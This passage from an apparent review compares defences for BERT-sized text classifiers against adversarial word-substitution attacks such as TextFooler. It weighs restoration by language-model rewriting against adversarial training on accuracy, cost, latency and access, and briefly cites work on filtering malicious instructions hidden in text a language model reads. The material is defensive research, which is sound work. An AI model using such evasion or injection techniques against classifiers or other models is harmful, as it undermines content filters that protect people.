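The order changed when BERT was combined with DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT. All three rival ensembles of these five classifiers in the experiment had a lower worst-case rate than either rewriting method with BERT alone. An attacker has to find wording that misleads several models in an ensemble at once. Adding rewordings to the five classifiers lowered the worst-case rate again, from 24.4 to 19.7 per cent.

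Chai and colleagues support the averaging with a mathematical bound. Suppose the classifier's probabilities for texts with the same meaning have a mean that lies a distance δ from the decision threshold, on the correct side, and a variance of σ². With N rewordings plus the original,

probability of a correct label ≥ 1 − σ² ÷ [(N + 1)δ²]

If σ is 0.2 and δ is 0.3, the bound is 0.56 for the original alone and 0.91 with four rewordings added. But the calculation assumes that the predictions are independent, and rewordings of one text tend to share its peculiarities. It also assumes that the incoming text is typical of the group, when an attacker has selected it because the classifier gets it wrong. The bound explains why more rewordings should help, but it doesn't guarantee protection against an attack.

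The gaps between defences shrank in a second experiment, in which Chai and colleagues gave every defence five classifiers and, if it lacked one, a way of producing varied copies of the text. ExplainDrive, an attack that no defence had trained on, succeeded 13.2 per cent of the time against their full system, which also includes adversarial training, and 16.3 per cent of the time against the expanded version of ordinary adversarial training. It had succeeded 63.4 per cent of the time against adversarial training with BERT alone. Some of that drop may be due to the test itself, because every system in the second experiment faced the same ready-made adversarial texts.

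Removing parts of the full system shows roughly how much each contributes. Replacing the five classifiers with BERT lowered the F1 score on familiar attacks from 84.9 to 76.0 per cent. Omitting adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.6 to 81.7 per cent on familiar attacks and from 82.9 to 79.3 per cent on ExplainDrive. For harmful posts, restoration therefore protects a single model better than training does, but a defender who can run several models gains more from combining the two than from using only one.

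### Rivals' scores depend on who runs them

In nearly all these comparisons, the people who designed the winning method also ran the losing ones. They know their own method's settings well and have less reason to tune a rival's, so the same defence can perform very differently when another team tests it.

| Defence | Result in its own paper | Result in a rival's paper |
|---|---|---|
| SHIELD, TextFooler on film reviews | Accuracy up 33 points with RoBERTa | Surviving share up 1.4 points with BERT |
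| ADFAR, TextFooler on SST-2 | Accuracy up 34.0 points | Surviving share up 14.7 points |
| Mask-and-fill, TextFooler or a variant | Accuracy up 48.2 points on IMDB | Attack success rate up 5.2 points on PHEME |
| RanMASK, unaltered AG News texts | 91.1 per cent correct with RoBERTa | 39.9 per cent correct with BERT |

Differences in classifiers, datasets and attack settings account for some of these contrasts. For example, mask-and-fill may work badly on tweets of about 21 words because each wrong filling changes a large part of the text. But such differences can't explain the last row. In the benchmark, RanMASK with BERT scored 91.7 per cent on unaltered AG News texts, so a score of 39.9 in *TextShelter* almost certainly means something went wrong in the rerun. RanMASK's small gains with BERT in that comparison should therefore not count as evidence.

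Even two outside teams can get different results for the same method. On AG News under TextFooler, SAFER raised accuracy by 12.7 points in the benchmark but lowered the surviving share by 2.5 points in Gupta and colleagues' tests. Retraining on attacked texts gained 19.5 points in the benchmark and 0.9 in Gupta and colleagues' tests, although the two teams may have made their training examples differently. If Gupta and colleagues had obtained the benchmark's results for these two methods, ATINTER would still have led on AG News, but by much less.

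Published comparisons sometimes omit competing methods or contain errors. Gupta and colleagues left out DISP because they couldn't get its code to run, so their comparison contains no other dedicated restoration method. In the mask-and-fill paper, undefended RoBERTa has the same five scores on IMDB as on AG News, which suggests that somebody copied one row into the other.

These problems make small differences unreliable, whichever family they favour. The large gap between language-model rewriting and single-model training on PHEME is more convincing because it appears with two different rewriting methods under all four attacks. An independent test of ATINTER, a prompted rewriter and FreeLB++ under the same live attack would still provide much better evidence than any of the present tables.

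### Whether the ranking holds for large language models

The classifiers in these comparisons are small and old by current standards. Even Chai and colleagues, in 2025, used five models from 2018 and 2019. *TextShelter* claims results on large language models, but the largest classifier it tests is BERT, with about 110 million parameters. None of the five comparisons includes attacks on a modern chat model.

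Restoration methods often bring in a larger model than the one they protect. ATINTER's standard rewriter has about twice as many parameters as BERT, and LLaMA is many times larger. The trained defences keep the classifier at its original size. Some of restoration's lead may therefore exist because the larger model handles damaged text better, and that part would shrink if the classifier were equally capable. Gupta and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a rewriter with 60 million parameters, smaller than BERT, barely helped.

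The direct evidence on large language models covers only restoration. Lin and Zhao (2024) tested GPT-3.5 as the classifier and showed that cleaning the text first can help. They compared this with an undefended model, so their tests don't show whether it helps more than retraining would.

Language-model rewriting protects harmful-content detectors of BERT's size better than single-model training, just as it does classifiers of film reviews and news. It is not yet known which approach works better for classifiers built on large language models. A company that rents such a model through a query service can't run FreeLB++ on it, so restoration may be more practical there, whether or not it is stronger. A defender with an open model could try both, but the results for smaller classifiers give little basis for predicting which would work better.

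## What each family costs to run and maintain

A defence processes every text that reaches the classifier, and most of these texts come from people who aren't attacking it. The defence can mislabel some of their texts or slow down every answer. It may also need more hardware, training or access to the classifier than the defender has, and accuracy under attack doesn't measure any of these problems.

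### Accuracy on ordinary text

Gupta and colleagues measured clean accuracy for the same BERT classifiers and defences they attacked. The figures are percentages, and the last column gives the average change in percentage points.

| Defence | SST-2 | MR | MNLI | AG News | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 94.9 | – |
| ATINTER | 92.0 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 94.7 | −0.3 |
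| Adversarial training | 88.4 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 94.1 | −1.9 |
| SAFER | 89.3 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 91.2 | −2.8 |
| SHIELD | 88.8 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 92.4 | −3.1 |
| ADFAR | 89.9 | 82.4 | 78.1 | 92.4 | −3.1 |
| Sample Shielding | 76.8 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 90.8 | −17.5 |

The SST-2 figures come from the dataset's 872 validation texts, so ATINTER's loss of 0.4 points amounts to three or four texts, while adversarial training mislabelled about 35 more. Sample Shielding's random samples keep about 13 words of a typical news item but only three of an SST-2 text, which is often too few to judge its sentiment. Its 41.4 per cent accuracy on MNLI is not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three labels.

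Training does better on clean text in other experiments. In their mask-and-fill paper, Li and colleagues found that FreeLB raised BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB from 94.1 to 96.0 per cent, while their own purification system lowered it to 93.0. On AG News, FreeLB lowered it from 92.0 to 90.5 per cent and purification lowered it to 90.6. *TextShelter* also reports that adversarial training preserved clean accuracy relatively well, and attributes this to leaving the input unchanged. On AG News and Yahoo! Answers, the language-model rewriter in *Large Language Model Text Adversarial Defense Method Based on Disturbance Detection* was up to 2.7 points less accurate on clean text than SEM, which trains the classifier on merged synonyms.

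Training can also lower accuracy by far more than any of these figures. ASCC, for example, lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB by about 15 points. A defender therefore can't predict the loss from the family alone and has to measure it on their own texts.

### When a small loss outweighs a large gain

Suppose 1 per cent of incoming texts are adversarial, and a defence lowers accuracy by 2 points on ordinary texts but raises it by 50 points on adversarial ones. Out of 10,000 texts, the defence correctly labels 50 more of the 100 adversarial texts but mislabels 198 more of the 9,900 ordinary ones. It therefore makes 148 more mistakes in total, which lowers overall accuracy by 1.48 points.

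In general, if a is the share of texts that are adversarial, l the loss on ordinary texts and g the gain on attacked ones,

change in overall accuracy = a × g − (1 − a) × l

The change is zero when

a = l ÷ (l + g)

In the example, this break-even share is 2 ÷ 52, or about 3.8 per cent. If a smaller share of texts is adversarial, the defence causes more mistakes than it prevents.

The next table applies the formula to Gupta and colleagues' TextFooler results, with their survival rates converted into accuracy on all attacked texts. Losses and gains are in points.

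| Defence | SST-2, loss | SST-2, gain | SST-2, break-even | AG News, loss | AG News, gain | AG News, break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATINTER | 0.4 | 17.6 | 2% | 0.2 | 51.9 | 0.4% |
| ADFAR | 2.5 | 13.1 | 16% | 2.5 | 36.6 | 6% |
| SAFER | 3.1 | 3.3 | 48% | 3.7 | −3.0 | Never |
| SHIELD | 3.6 | 1.4 | 72% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 66% |
| Adversarial training | 4.0 | 0.6 | 87% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% |
| Sample Shielding | 15.6 | 0.6 | 96% | 4.1 | 30.5 | 12% |

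By this measure, only ATINTER would be worth running on a site where one text in 50 is adversarial, and on SST-2 even ATINTER would barely break even. But the break-even shares for adversarial training and SHIELD are high largely because their gains were tiny in this test, and other teams found much bigger gains. In the 2021 benchmark, FreeLB++ raised accuracy on AG News both with and without an attack, so no break-even share applies.

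The break-even share also depends on the attack. In the mask-and-fill paper, FreeLB lowered clean accuracy on AG News by 1.5 points. It raised accuracy under TextFooler by 7.3 points when the attack had 12 candidates per word, but by only 0.7 points when it had 50. The break-even share was therefore 17 per cent against the weaker attack and 68 per cent against the stronger one.

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. If a mistake on an attacked text does k times as much harm as one on an ordinary text, the break-even share becomes

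a = l ÷ (l + k × g)

A fraudulent email that gets through a filter can cost someone their savings, while a newsletter in the spam folder is a nuisance. With k = 10, the break-even share in the first example falls from 3.8 to 0.4 per cent. At an attack share of 1 per cent, the defence is worthwhile if k is about 4 or more. The weight k can also be less than 1. A forum might consider deleting an innocent comment worse than missing a disguised insult, and with k = 0.5 the break-even share rises to 7.4 per cent.

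The share of inputs that are attacks is hard to estimate, partly because attackers send many drafts. TextFooler averaged 95 queries for each SST-2 text, and mislabelling a draft harms nobody if the attacker never publishes it. Counting all suspicious queries would therefore overstate a defence's usefulness.

### Putting a detector first

A detector can reduce the loss on ordinary text by sending only suspicious texts to the defence. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of attacked texts and 2 per cent of ordinary ones, the rate Yang and Li report for their detector. If the defence again loses 2 points on the ordinary texts it receives, the loss over all ordinary texts is 0.04 points, while the gain on attacked texts is still 45. The break-even share of attacked texts is then below 0.1 per cent.

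This calculation is optimistic, because the ordinary texts that a detector flags are probably unusual and easier to damage. It also assumes that the repair does little damage. RAPID, Yang and Li's method, tries to change the label of every flagged text, so with two labels nearly every false alarm could become a mistake. That would lower accuracy by almost 2 points, and the break-even share would be about 4 per cent, no better than without a detector.

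On clean text, Yang and Li's jointly trained classifier ranged from 0.4 points less accurate than an ordinary BERT on AG News to 0.16 points more accurate on Yahoo! Answers. This comparison seems to cover only the joint training, before any repair, so it doesn't show how much harm the false alarms do. MC²F relies on the same kind of selection, moving only unusual embeddings, and its developers say it preserves clean accuracy.

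### Time for each text

Gupta and colleagues timed the defences on 100 ordinary and 100 attacked texts. SHIELD averaged 22 milliseconds per text and ATINTER 95. ATINTER is slower because it runs two models and its rewriter generates text one word fragment at a time. For a million texts a day, SHIELD would need about 6 hours of computing and ATINTER 26, so a single machine handling one text at a time couldn't run ATINTER fast enough. Gupta and colleagues suggest using a faster rewriter that generates all the words at once or edits only those that need changing.

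Voting is often slower still. The table shows how many times each defence runs a model for one text.

| Defence | Model runs for each text |
|---|---|
| Retrained classifier, such as FreeLB++ | 1 classification |
| ATINTER | 1 rewrite and 1 classification |
| Rewording by GPT-4o | 3 rewrites and 3 classifications |
| Mask-and-fill purification | 10 fillings and 10 classifications |
| Sample Shielding | 100 classifications |
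| RanMASK | 100 classifications, or 5,000 to certify the label |

A graphics processor can classify many copies at once, so 100 votes need not take 100 times as long as one, but the defender still pays for the computing. SAFER was the slowest defence in the timing test by Gupta and colleagues because it averages over many synonyms.

Voting and averaging take less computing if most of it is done only once. DiffuseDef, which Alotaibi and Ahmed note can be attached to any encoder, encodes the text once and then repeats only a small extra layer, five times for each of ten copies. If that layer takes about as much computing as one of BERT's 12 layers, the 50 repetitions add about as much as four more runs of BERT.

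A restorer built on a large language model adds a longer delay. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) gives an indication of the delay from a related problem, removing harmful instructions hidden in text that a language model will read. One filter that uses a language model added more than 600 milliseconds per input, and an ordinary language-model call took between 1 and 7 seconds. Even a one-word verdict takes noticeable time, and a restorer has to write out the whole text. The paper's own filter, which compares sentences using a smaller model, took between 57 and 325 milliseconds.

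*TextShelter* reports that its three repairs take less than 2 seconds altogether, or less than 5 for very long texts, and describes this as fast enough for practical use. Half a second hardly matters to someone posting a film review, but delays this long would be a serious problem for a service that has to label thousands of messages a second.

*ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses a language model to explain each repair as well as write the repaired text. The model has to generate more text, but the explanations could save time for a moderator who reviews the changes. The explanations need checking, though. In one, "gaol" is described as a homophone of "goal", but it is an old spelling of "jail" and is pronounced the same way. Another includes the claim that the writer probably spelled "girl" as "gurl" to get past a child-safety filter, which can't be determined from the spelling alone.

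With a detector, the average time per text depends on the share of texts it flags. RAPID labels an ordinary text in 6 to 8 milliseconds but takes 0.6 to 4.6 seconds to repair a flagged one. On Amazon reviews, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would raise the average for ordinary texts from 7 to about 90 milliseconds, close to ATINTER's time, although the two teams used different hardware.

A detector also lets an attacker waste the defender's computing power. In a test on AG News, Yang and Li needed 1.2 seconds to process 200 ordinary texts and 299 seconds to process 200 texts altered by PWWS. An attacker could overload the service with a stream of crude attacks, even if none succeeded. Yang and Li's claim that their repair takes nearly 50 per cent less computing than the attack it undoes holds only in their best cases. In three of their 12 combinations of dataset and attack, the repair took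 longer.

### Training, access and upkeep

A trained defence needs most of its extra computing at the start, during training. FreeLB++ searches for 30 steps on each batch of AG News texts, so training takes roughly 30 times as long as usual, but the finished classifier runs at normal speed. ATINTER takes 73 milliseconds longer than SHIELD for every text, which adds about 20 hours of computing a day for a service that handles a million texts daily. By using a trained defence, a busy service could save enough computing within days to offset a long training run, while one that handles a few hundred texts a day might never do so.

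Training some restoration methods also takes many queries. Generating ATINTER's training examples from the 67,000 texts of SST-2, at 95 queries each, takes over 6 million queries, and for AG News it takes about 40 million. That would be very expensive if the defender had to pay for each query. But a rewriter trained on one classifier also helped protect others, so the defender can avoid this expense by generating the examples on a free model.

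RAPID needs three attacks on every training text. At the speeds that Yang and Li measured, attacking all 120,000 training texts in AG News would take nearly ten days on their single graphics card, and the 1.4 million questions in Yahoo! Answers would take about eight months. Yang and Li used only part of these datasets because of the computing required. *TextShelter* reports that its defense takes up to 48 hours to prepare. The preparation requires no attacks on the classifier or access to it.

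Access matters most for a defender who rents a classifier and can only send it texts and read its answers.

| Access the defender needs | Defences |
|---|---|
| Sending texts and reading labels | Spelling correction, TextShelter, language-model rewriters, Sample Shielding |
| Class probabilities and word counts from the training data | FGWS |
| The classifier's gradients | TextShield |
| The encoder's output | TMD, DiffuseDef |
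| Permission to retrain all or part of the classifier | FreeLB++, ASCC, SEM, SHIELD, ADFAR, RAPID |

The first row contains mostly restoration methods, but a renter can also use Sample Shielding. It would multiply the bill by 100 if the company charged for each query. A renter who uses ATINTER pays for one classification per text and runs the rewriter on their own machine. Restoration through an outside service requires the defender to send every text to another company, which may be unacceptable for medical notes or private messages.

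Developers have to repeat adversarial training whenever they update a classifier, for instance to add a category, whereas a separate rewriter can stay in place. Gupta and colleagues suggest that one rewriter shared by many classifiers would be easier to maintain, though they leave building it to future work. But a restorer becomes outdated as the language changes. A spelling corrector may change the name of a new product or politician to another word until someone adds the name to its dictionary. A longer list of look-alike characters covers more attacks but takes longer to search.

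### Paying for both

A defender who can retrain the classifier can also put a restoration step in front of it. Yang and Li provide the clearest comparison of these options, because they tested RAPID with and without its adversarial training, as well as adversarial training alone. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in per cent, on texts attacked with TextFooler.

| Dataset | Adversarial training only | Detection and repair only | Both |
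|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 61.9 | 87.3 | 92.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 38.8 | 56.7 | 70.5 |
| SST-2 | 31.2 | 85.8 | 89.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 49.5 | 92.8 | 94.0 |

Combining repair with the training worked best on every dataset and helped most on Yahoo! Answers, where repair alone left the most mistakes. Adding the training changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points and didn't slow down the finished system. Part of the benefit came from better detection. On Yahoo! Answers, the training raised the share of attacked texts detected from 78.7 to 87.5 per cent. However, Yang and Li repaired the texts only after the attack had finished, so the attack never searched for changes that would survive the repair.

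In the small mask-and-fill experiment by Li and colleagues, the attack queried the defended system. Adversarial training raised purification's accuracy under TextFooler by 14 points, but the system made one more mistake on 100 unaltered reviews.

Training can also replace some of the work at run time. The adversarially trained classifier scored 63 per cent with a single refilled copy, nine points below the ordinary classifier with ten copies, but used about a tenth of the computation. A defender with a tight limit on response time might prefer that combination to purification alone. Someone who rents the classifier can't use it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a defender can no longer simply plug in their combined system.
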